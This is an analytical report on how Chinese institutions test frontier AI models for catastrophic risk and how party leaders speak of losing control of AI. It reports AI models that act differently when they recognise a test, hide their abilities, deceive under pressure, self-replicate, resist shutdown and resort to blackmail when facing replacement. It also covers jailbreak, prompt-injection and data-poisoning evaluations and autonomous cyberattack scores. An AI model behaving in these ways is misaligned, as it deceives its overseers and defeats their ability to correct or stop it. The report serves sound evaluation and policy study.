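Shanghai AI Laboratory itself called its red and yellow lines "preliminary", and said it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Tse and colleagues write that estimates of the remaining risk are especially uncertain for open-weight models, and that developers should report this uncertainty. A Concordia AI researcher contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford and several American universities.

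A developer may also get a reassuring test result because a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Tse and colleagues accept that this is a growing problem and recommend that developers disclose whether their safety monitors check a model's full internal reasoning or only its final answer. Disclosure would help outsiders judge a test, but the reasoning might still not reflect what the model is doing. They also warn that successive releases can together create a large risk even if each one looks acceptable, and want developers to review their thresholds periodically.

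Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write the framework's thresholds and runs the tests, but it also develops its own models, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set. The companion partly addresses this by recommending outside audits with full access to a model, and the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. But neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI is a regulator, so developers can ignore these recommendations as well as the framework itself.

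There is little evidence that anyone has adopted the framework. According to a publication list on a Tsinghua University website, international AI safety institutions have adopted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but the list does not name them. Z.AI helped write the companion, which is better evidence of interest from a major developer. Tse and colleagues also point to Z.AI's release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. The company first let vetted security partners examine the model, then gave more people access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety tests. This resembles the companion's recommendations for the yellow zone. But the companion appeared three months after the release, so the company's practice may have shaped the guidance rather than the other way round.

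## What Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI measured

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI run the two main Chinese programmes that test AI models for catastrophic risk. The laboratory tests a selection of models in depth and has published two rounds of results, in July 2025 and February 2026. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which opened in late 2025, repeatedly scores models from many developers to track whether the risk is growing. The programmes are not fully independent of each other. Concordia AI helped write the framework that the laboratory applies, and AI Frontiers credits both organisations with the first round of tests.

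### Seven areas in July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine came from American companies, eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one from the French company Mistral AI. None came from the laboratory itself. In its July 2025 report, the laboratory assigned zones in six of the seven areas and found no model in the red zone.

| Area | What the tests measured | Zone in July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
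|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Whether a model could break into a server and develop a working attack | Green for all | More realistic networks, and a method for repairing flaws |
| Biology and chemistry | Whether it could correct faulty laboratory procedures, and whether it answered or refused hazardous questions | Yellow not ruled out for most | No update |
| Persuasion | Whether it could change the opinion of a person or another model | Yellow for most | Newer models, and training to resist persuasion |
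| Deception | Whether it stayed honest under pressure and showed its full ability in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether it secretly pursued a goal other than its developers' | Green for all | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Whether it could copy itself to another machine without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | A scenario with scarce resources and a threat of shutdown |
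| Collusion | Whether several AI agents could commit fraud together | None | No update |

Only reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The reasoning that makes a model more useful may therefore also make it harder to control. Collusion has no zone because the laboratory considers it a systemic risk and thinks such risks can't be judged from a single model's abilities.

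In biology, the laboratory tested both knowledge and refusal because a model that can explain how to make something dangerous may still refuse to do so. The troubleshooting test covers more practical help with experiments. A beginner following written instructions may still fail, and a model that finds the mistake makes the work much easier. The laboratory wrote that it would need detailed studies of possible threats to reach a firmer conclusion.

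The yellow result for persuasion shows that most of the models could influence people, but it is weaker evidence that they would deceive people to do so. The testers counted a large change of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a model could score highly by making honest and convincing arguments.

To compare risk with general ability, the laboratory first converted each benchmark score to a scale from 0 to 1:

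scaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

On GAIA, a test of practical tasks such as searching the web and handling files, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3. The lowest score in the group was 4.9 and the highest was 61.2, by OpenAI's o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1's scaled score was therefore (50.3 − 4.9) ÷ (61.2 − 4.9), or about 0.81. If a new model with a score of 90 had joined the group, DeepSeek-R1's scaled score would have dropped to about 0.53, even though its own test score hadn't changed. The scaled scores therefore can't show progress from one round to the next, though they can rank models within a round.

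### Version 1.5

For the second round, Liu and colleagues chose 13 models that were available by 31 January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. None were from DeepSeek, which had two models in the first round. The other five came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. No model was in both rounds, so the results cannot show whether any particular model became safer or more dangerous.

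The laboratory had several reasons for a new round after only seven months. Models had become better at reasoning and coding, and more people were using them as agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of the use recorded by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The laboratory cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, agents in early December 2026 could handle tasks nearly three times as long as when the second round closed.

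Unlike the summary table for the first round, the one for the second has no column for zones. It shows which model did best at cyberattacks in early 2026, but not whether that model had crossed the yellow line. The laboratory also did not update its biological and chemical tests, although these had given the least certain result in 2025.

### A cyber score worked by hand

The second round's most detailed figures come from PACEbench, a test of whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack on its own. The laboratory expanded it to 32 challenges in four settings:

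- **A, one computer:** 17 challenges, each with a single known flaw.
- **B, several computers:** seven challenges, most of which include harmless machines that the agent has to rule out.
- **C, a chained attack:** five challenges in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next.
- **D, a defended target:** three challenges in which an up-to-date firewall protects a website with a flaw.

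The agent had up to five attempts at each challenge. The laboratory averaged the results in each setting and gave more weight to the two settings with several machines:

total = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

| Model | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
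| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
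| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sum is 0.118 + 0.111 + 0.040 + 0.067 = 0.336, which matches the published total apart from rounding. Its score of 0.590 in the first setting means it broke into ten of the 17 single computers. A model that broke into all 17 but failed everywhere else would get a total of 0.2.

The table and text are inconsistent in places. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but their table shows one success in three for three models. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, only slightly above Qwen3-max. They also name Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest model, although two others scored lower. They define each challenge as all or nothing, but a score of 0.133 in the chained setting is less than one success in five, so the laboratory must have given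 credit for part of an attack.

That would fit its description of the hardest challenge, which no model completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next. They lost track of the overall goal or failed to use what they had learned from the first break-in. Agents also wasted effort on harmless machines and missed the ones with flaws. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-best score against single computers but fell behind Qwen3-max, Doubao and GLM-4.7 when there were several. A model that can exploit a flaw that someone points out may not be able to find one in a real network.

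The laboratory also used AI agents for defence. In its red team and blue team method, one agent attacks a website and reports how it got in. A second agent uses the report and the website's source code to write a repair. The first agent then attacks again. The laboratory counted a repair as successful only if the attack failed and the website still worked. Liu and colleagues report that this method raised the rate of successful repairs.

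### Persuasion, bad data and changing agents

The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. The laboratory then trained models to resist persuasion by other models, which reduced the change in their opinions by up to 62 per cent without harming their general abilities. The method protects models rather than people from manipulation.

When misaligned examples made up 1 to 5 per cent of the training data, models became less honest on subjects that the examples did not cover. Removing some of the examples helped only a little, so any company that trains a model on conversations with its users would have to find nearly all the bad ones.

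The laboratory also studied what it calls "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its memory or makes new tools. An agent may remember a shortcut that earned a good score and use it again where it causes harm, or reuse a tool that has a security flaw. Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also observed agents running on software called OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Reading and reacting to other agents' posts did not appear to make these agents less safe.

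### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI's platform covered 15 developers when it opened, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It measures risk in four domains: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Unlike the laboratory's tests, it leaves out persuasion and collusion, which brings it closer to the usual scope of Western company frameworks.

In each domain, a model receives a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well its safeguards hold. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is highest for a model that is very capable and has weak safeguards. Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model X scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety, model Y scores 60 and 40, and model Z scores 50 and 60. X and Y are on the frontier, but Z is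 not because Y is both more capable and less safe than Z.

The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, showed record indices in every domain. Over the previous year the highest index that any model had reached rose by:

- 50 per cent for loss of control;
- 38 per cent for biological risks;
- 31 per cent for cyber offence;
- 17 per cent for chemical risks.

These are running maximums, so they can never fall. One capable and badly protected model could raise the maximum even if every other developer had improved. The figures are good evidence that the worst case became worse, but they do not describe the typical model.

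The increases came from gains on individual tests. In a year, the best score on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. On CyBench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges the laboratory also uses, the best score rose from 25 to 40. The best scores on the first two tests are close to the maximum, so those tests will soon no longer be useful for comparing strong models.

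In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which supports the laboratory's caution about that area. Safeguards had not kept up with the models' abilities. On one benchmark, 40 per cent of the models refused more than four-fifths of harmful biological requests, but on another only 15 per cent did. The difference shows how much a Safety Score can depend on which questions the testers choose.

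Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, and they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. The laboratory's yellow-zone results for deception and self-replication had also come from reasoning models. The two programmes used different tests, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, even though the organisations work together.

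Concordia AI assessed the risk of loss of control partly with MASK, a test of honesty. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. But a low score is indirect evidence of the risk, since a model can give false answers without being able to escape human control.

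### The 2026 reports

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The safeguards had improved from a low base, with only 40 per cent of models in the first report scoring above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training.

A likely reason for the split is that developers know how to reduce misuse. They can train a model to refuse a request for a weapon and check whether it does. Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so a list of forbidden requests can't cover it. The laboratory's finding that safety reminders barely helped its agents is consistent with this explanation.

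Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This rise was much larger than the increases of 17 to 50 per cent over a year in the first report. Some of it could come from the new version, because harder tests or different weights can change every model's index at once. An increase is still plausible, since other testers also found much stronger cyber abilities that summer. Developers have no obligation to act when their models cross a threshold on the platform.

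### Chinese and American models

In the laboratory's February 2026 figures, the best American model at autonomous cyberattacks scored about three-quarters higher than the best Chinese one. The four American models averaged about 0.20 and the six Chinese models 0.14. But three Chinese models beat Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, and Grok 4, also American, came last.

By July 2026 the strongest American models were well ahead of Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 on a different set of tests. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* summarises a joint evaluation by the British AI safety institute and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The American models also ran code of their choice on a target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The tests differ too much from PACEbench to prove that the gap widened, but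 they show that the laboratory's January results, in which even the best agents stalled after the first machine, are a poor guide to the leading models later in the year.

Concordia AI's risk index counts safeguards as well as capabilities, so a less capable model does not necessarily have a lower index. In the first report, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four domains, although they included some of the most capable models, and they were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, while the index of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in the biological domain. The sharpest increase for loss of control was in an American family, xAI's Grok, so a developer's country alone is a poor predictor of a model's safeguards.

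Concordia AI also found that open-weight and proprietary models had broadly similar levels of capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The best models were mostly proprietary. For open-weight models, a Safety Score applies only to the version the developer released, since anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

### Limits of the results

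Both programmes rely heavily on public benchmarks, and a developer may train a model on the questions by accident or to get a better score. PACEbench has a similar weakness, because it uses known flaws from public collections and some solutions are available online. A successful agent may be recalling a published attack. That would still help a criminal against an out-of-date system, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can find new flaws. The laboratory did find that a written solution didn't always help, as some models failed with detailed guidance and succeeded with a simple hint.

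The tests can also underestimate a model. PACEbench agents had to stop after 80 steps in the simplest setting and 150 in the others, and all used the same software for planning and running commands. A well-funded attacker could allow more steps and adapt the software to the model. Grok 4's very low score might reflect refusals or a poor match with the software rather than a lack of skill.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. A model that behaves better than usual during a test gets a Safety Score that is too high, and a model that hides its abilities gets a Capability Score that is too low. Either error makes the Risk Index too low. The laboratory tests directly for hidden ability, but a model might recognise those tests too.

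The tests are also limited by access. In its first round the laboratory tested every proprietary model through the same public access that paying customers have, and Concordia AI scores models that developers have already made available. The advantage is that the testers don't need a company to volunteer, whereas CAICT invites companies to register for its tests and then issues certificates, as ChinAI reports. But a company may use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. Tests of released models also cannot detect agents operating inside an AI company without their developers' knowledge. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have begun to do this, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), after it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

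A single index also doesn't show why a model is risky. A very capable model with good safeguards could have the same index as a weaker model with almost none. The developer of the weaker model could reduce its risk quickly by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer of the very capable model needs to protect the weights and keep looking for new jailbreaks, because the danger is that someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards.

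## What the industry ministry's think tank tests

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tests AI largely as a service to companies. It runs its main set of tests, the AI Safety Benchmark, through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which invites developers to take part. Some tests cover a frontier risk, the use of AI models to write cyberattacks. Others cover content that Chinese rules forbid or faults that make a product unreliable.

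### From a question set to a certificate

CAICT published the benchmark's first results in April 2024. Such a benchmark is a large set of prompts with rules for judging the answers. Testers give each model the same prompts, often reworded to trick it, and count how often it gives an unsafe or false answer. According to CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), the benchmark contains more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, and more than 30 organisations joined in launching the tests. The items fall into three categories: bottom lines and red lines, data security, and social ethics.

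The first version included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. These resembled the alignment evaluations that Western researchers had proposed a year earlier. Later rounds were narrower. At the end of 2024 CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The attacks used in the tests included prompt injection, in which someone inserts hostile instructions into the material a model reads. The May 2025 update covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

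In mid-2025 ChinAI's *Abandoned?* concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. Ding, who writes the newsletter, withdrew that judgement after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Ding had also found that only CAICT, of three Chinese benchmark developers, published regular updates. SuperCLUE-Safety, from a leading Chinese benchmarking group, had added no new models since January 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES had not changed since December 2023. Ding thinks CAICT has kept going partly because the alliance gives it a way to bring in companies.

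In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five areas: content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round and promised certificates to participants. Developers can show the certificates to customers, so they have a commercial reason to take part even if their managers care little about catastrophic risk.

### The test of 15 coding models

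CAICT's most substantial published work on a frontier risk is its test of 15 open-source coding models, released in July 2025. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November.

Its testers looked for two kinds of problem. A model might malfunction, for example by writing faulty code, or someone might misuse it to write malware. They set three types of task:

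- **Text to code:** the model writes a program from a description in ordinary language.
- **Code to code:** the model rewrites an existing program, perhaps to make it malicious.
- **Code to text:** the model turns code into a written description.

To make the tasks realistic, CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky examples and added prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack.

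CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The text-to-code tasks gave the most worrying results. Concordia AI reports that people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The second figure may be a share of all attempts or only of the working attack code, in which case it amounts to about 3 per cent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted malicious rewriting only 53.7 per cent of the time.

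These figures are good evidence of weak safeguards, but they show less about how much damage an attacker could do. Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber tests required breaking into a defended network, which is harder than getting working attack code. The overall ratings are also hard to interpret because they cover both malfunction and misuse. A model rated "medium" might write poor code or be too willing to write malware, and these problems need different remedies.

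### One test format for three purposes

CAICT uses much the same format for its cyber tests, which count attack code, as for its tests for forbidden content and factual errors. In each case, testers collect a model's outputs, decide what counts as a failure and report how often it occurs. A Western company would probably give these subjects to separate teams.

The clearest example of content control is a joint test of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 by CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI. This matters to Chinese providers because a filter that checks only the final answer could miss forbidden material in the reasoning. But the percentage does not show how serious the material was.

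Western safety researchers also read models' reasoning, often to look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. CAICT's January 2026 report recommends reading both reasoning and output to catch models that appear to follow the rules while breaking them, and cites work by OpenAI. In the published DeepSeek result, however, CAICT and Ant used the reasoning to look for sensitive content, applying a technique from research on loss of control to an older Chinese concern.

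The third purpose is to check product quality. All 15 models in one set of CAICT tests hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time, and CAICT put the rate for multimodal models above 30 per cent. Such results matter to a bank or hospital that wants to use AI, whether or not it worries about frontier risk. CAICT's November 2025 report also describes a fault that Peking University researchers found in DeepSeek R1. A short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make the model reason without stopping. This is a software fault that wastes computing power, not a case of a model resisting human control.

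The meaning of "red line" has changed along with the method. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 used the term for dangerous abilities and behaviour. CAICT's January report says its benchmark helps companies keep to the bottom lines and red lines of *compliance*, and describes the tests as a response to content security. The report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities separately, where it covers the work of METR and the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Chinese company could therefore pass a test of "red lines" without anyone checking for the abilities on the scientists' list.

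In November 2025, CAICT wrote that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use overlapping methods, but that foreign testers pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. Chinese testers concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The institutions behind the research help explain the difference. Four people from CAICT, AIIA, the industry ministry and the police ministry wrote the January report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

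### Why loss of control ranks below data leaks

CAICT's November report also proposes that the government and industry divide their attention by ranking risks according to how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarises the result as follows:

| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
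| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses of AI that are still being tried out, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

CAICT counts "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness as frontier risks, and says that the dangers of AGI call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But in this ranking, a leak from a customer-service chatbot is more urgent than the loss of human control over an AI system.

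This order is defensible because a ministry think tank has limited staff and chatbots already handle private data. Testers can measure leaks now and tell companies how to prevent them, but they have no agreed way to measure the chance of losing control of a system that nobody has built.

The method may count the same fact twice. Loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because AGI is immature, and CAICT then lowers its priority again for the same reason. The method also doesn't account for how long preparation takes. If researchers need several years to develop reliable tests for loss of control, regulators who wait until the danger is likely won't have those tests when they need them.

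CAICT's own January report makes the low ranking harder to defend. It cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite an instruction to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, resorted to blackmail in up to 84 per cent of runs. These staged tests show that some of the behaviour relevant to loss of control can occur without AGI, though they do not show that a real loss of control is near.

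The same report recommends ways to detect such behaviour. Testers can obscure whether a model is in training, under test or in real use, so that it cannot behave well only when tested. They can also disguise a test of hidden abilities as an ordinary task. CAICT takes these methods from Anthropic, the British group Apollo Research and others, and reports no results from its own use of them.

CAICT thinks other governments have moved closer to its own position. It writes that attention worldwide has shifted from broad risks to the safety problems that hold back industry. One of its examples is Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. CAICT interprets the change as a turn towards practical applications. In the closing pages, it says AI that surpasses human intelligence is far off, but that the risks deserve close attention.

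### What the tests leave out

CAICT publishes most of its results without saying which model received which score. Alibaba supplied nine of the 15 coding models, and only four of the 15 received a rating better than medium risk, so at least five Alibaba models must have been rated medium or high risk. But a company choosing between two Qwen models can't tell from these results which one is safer.

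Anonymity may be needed to get companies to cooperate, since a company has less reason to join a voluntary test that could embarrass it. But CAICT did not need permission to test the coding models, because anyone could download them. Other governments' testers name Chinese models. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart to the safety institutes, published an assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

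Another weakness is that the 15 coding models were already public when they were tested, so even a high-risk rating could not keep them from attackers. CAISI's assessment had the same problem, as it finished on 8 July 2026, three weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, voluntarily set aside two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights that August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

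The biggest gap is biology. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report, and called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. The January report mentions biochemical weapons only briefly, as an example of an event whose probability companies find hard to calculate. Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the subject out of a testing programme, since testing what models can do is one of the few ways to reduce it. Shanghai AI Laboratory had already run such tests in 2025.

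CAICT also admits in its January report that results from different institutions are hard to compare because the industry has not agreed on test methods, data sets or measures. Until the industry agrees on these, a "medium" rating from CAICT cannot be matched with a yellow zone in the Shanghai framework or a score on Concordia AI's platform.

### Whether the 2026 round filled the gaps

CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July 2026. ChinAI lists five categories and gives an example of a test in each:

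- safety within AI models, including another test of coding models;
- platforms for developing large models, and whether they are trustworthy;
- applications, such as AI features on smartphones;
- the use of AI for security work, including automation by AI agents;
- infrastructure, including how much coding an AI system does on its own.

The round covers a wider range of products than the 2025 coding tests, which suits a certification service. Two of the examples could also help assess frontier risk. Repeating the coding test could show whether safeguards against cyber misuse have improved, if CAICT keeps enough of the same questions. The test of autonomous coding might give early evidence that AI can take over AI research, but software companies could just as easily use it to measure productivity. None of the examples concerns biological weapons or a model that resists human control.

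CAICT said it would publish the results and issue certificates. It was still unclear in early December 2026 whether it had done so, or whether any results named the models. Certificates would identify the companies that had passed, but not those that had failed or not taken part.

The fixed schedule also makes it hard to test models before release. A developer could in principle register an unreleased model, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Unless Z.ai gave CAICT an early copy, GLM-5.2 was public before the tests could have finished, and GLM-5.3 came after they had closed.

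## How party leaders took up the language of losing control

In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks. Eight months later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference (WAIC) that measures against loss of control needed constant improvement. Party leaders had moved towards this wording in steps since the summer of 2024, leaving it mostly undefined at each step.

### The wording from 2024 to 2026

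The party's Central Committee adopted *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024) at its Third Plenum on 18 July 2024. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that party officials in the national legislature met the next day to study the decision and promised to carry out its tasks, so even a single clause could matter. In one clause, the committee called for a 人工智能安全监管制度, or "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in Sheehan's direct translation.

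The clause does not mention losing control. The leaders put it in a passage on public safety, near a demand for monitoring and early warning of biological hazards, and did not specify who should supervise or which systems they should cover. Official commentary in the following weeks did not clarify the clause. An explainer listed risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research on frontier safety technology.

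The leaders were more specific about methods in April 2025, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an expert usually lectures, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. According to Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials could use such systems against almost any danger. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that Xi had named no concrete scenario and no particular technology, not even large language models. The summary doesn't mention loss of control either.

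Xi used the Chinese term for losing control, 失控, at another study session on 30 January 2026. The session was about future industries, which Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026) says include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy and AI-driven robots. In the state media summary published the next day, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". The party journal Qiushi (2026) printed the speech on 1 June. In it, Xi repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wanted officials to prepare for new risks such as technology going out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data. He didn't say which technology, so the phrase could cover an AI agent or an engineered microbe.

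The January summary left out Xi's mention of loss of control. The April 2025 speech is also public only in summary, so the term's absence there is only weak evidence that the speech didn't include it.

Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his WAIC speech of 17 July, was about AI alone. Safety was the second of its four main points, after openness and growth. Xi asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously, repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

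The term 失控 comes near the end. In the official English version, Xi wants countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence ties this more closely to the pace of progress: the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control. This resembles Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, although there is no evidence that Xi had it in mind.

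In another passage, the English translation sounds more focused on safety than the Chinese original. Xi said that China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The official translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development.

In DigiChina's *Forum* on WAIC, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. But Xi did not say how people might lose control, how capable AI would have to be for the danger to begin, or who should intervene.

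### What "controllable" can mean

Chinese leaders have used the word "controllable" (可控) about AI since at least 2018. Arcesati notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to human oversight of machines.

| Meaning | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People can direct, correct or stop an AI system | Xi's demand in 2026 that AI stay "always under human control" |
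| Political control | The party decides what AI may tell the public | Security assessments that look for politically sensitive output |
| Cybersecurity | Operators keep attackers from tampering with a system | Official guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents, which warn of data poisoning and manipulated algorithms |
| Domestic technology | China can build and run AI without depending on foreigners | Xi's call in April 2025 for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software |

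Xi used 可控 ("controllable") in two of these senses in April 2025. When he spoke about chips and basic software, he meant independence from foreign suppliers. Later in Xinhua's summary, he said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, in connection with risk. Counting how often leaders say 可控 would therefore mix worries about American export controls with worries about AI itself.

Loss of control is a narrower term, but it also has an everyday meaning. The guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" next to system vulnerabilities, Reuters reported in *The Straits Times* (2026). A company whose agent deletes a customer database has lost control in this sense but can restore the data from a backup.

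Some party writers use "human control" more broadly. The day before Xi's speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that, in Arcesati's interpretation, extends the term to include people keeping their judgement and power. People could lose that kind of control even to a perfectly obedient AI system if they let it make all their decisions.

Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" also has a bureaucratic precedent. China Media Project (2024) explains that TC260's first safety framework, of September 2024, separated risks inherent (内生) in the technology from risks in its application. Arcesati thinks Xi's use of the distinction could mean that he worries about flaws in the design of models. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Graylin and colleagues, sees an overlap with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse. But TC260's inherent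 risks include the difficulty of explaining a model's output, which a regulator can worry about without expecting the model to resist its operators.

### Concern, leadership or leakage

Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment have come closest to reading the leaders' words as real concern about advanced AI. Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's 2025 forum that Xi had acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than ever before, and that the measures Xi listed suggested regulation would come soon. Sheehan was more cautious about the Third Plenum. He thought party leaders planned to act, but that nobody could yet tell which threats they meant.

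Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China also took the 2026 speech as a sign that the government would act. In DigiChina's forum on WAIC, Schaefer wrote that AI regulation had become much more important within the government, and expected more pre-release testing of models and stricter limits on what companies can release. Schaefer connected this to Xi's interest in stability, which covers much more than the behaviour of AI models.

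Others doubt that the leaders' thinking has changed so much. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the 2025 summary matched earlier party messages, even though the technology had changed greatly since 2018. The summary did not mention language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators were still concentrating on information control a year later. That is good evidence about the officials who would have to carry out Xi's instructions, but it is weaker evidence about Xi, whose thinking may have changed more than theirs.

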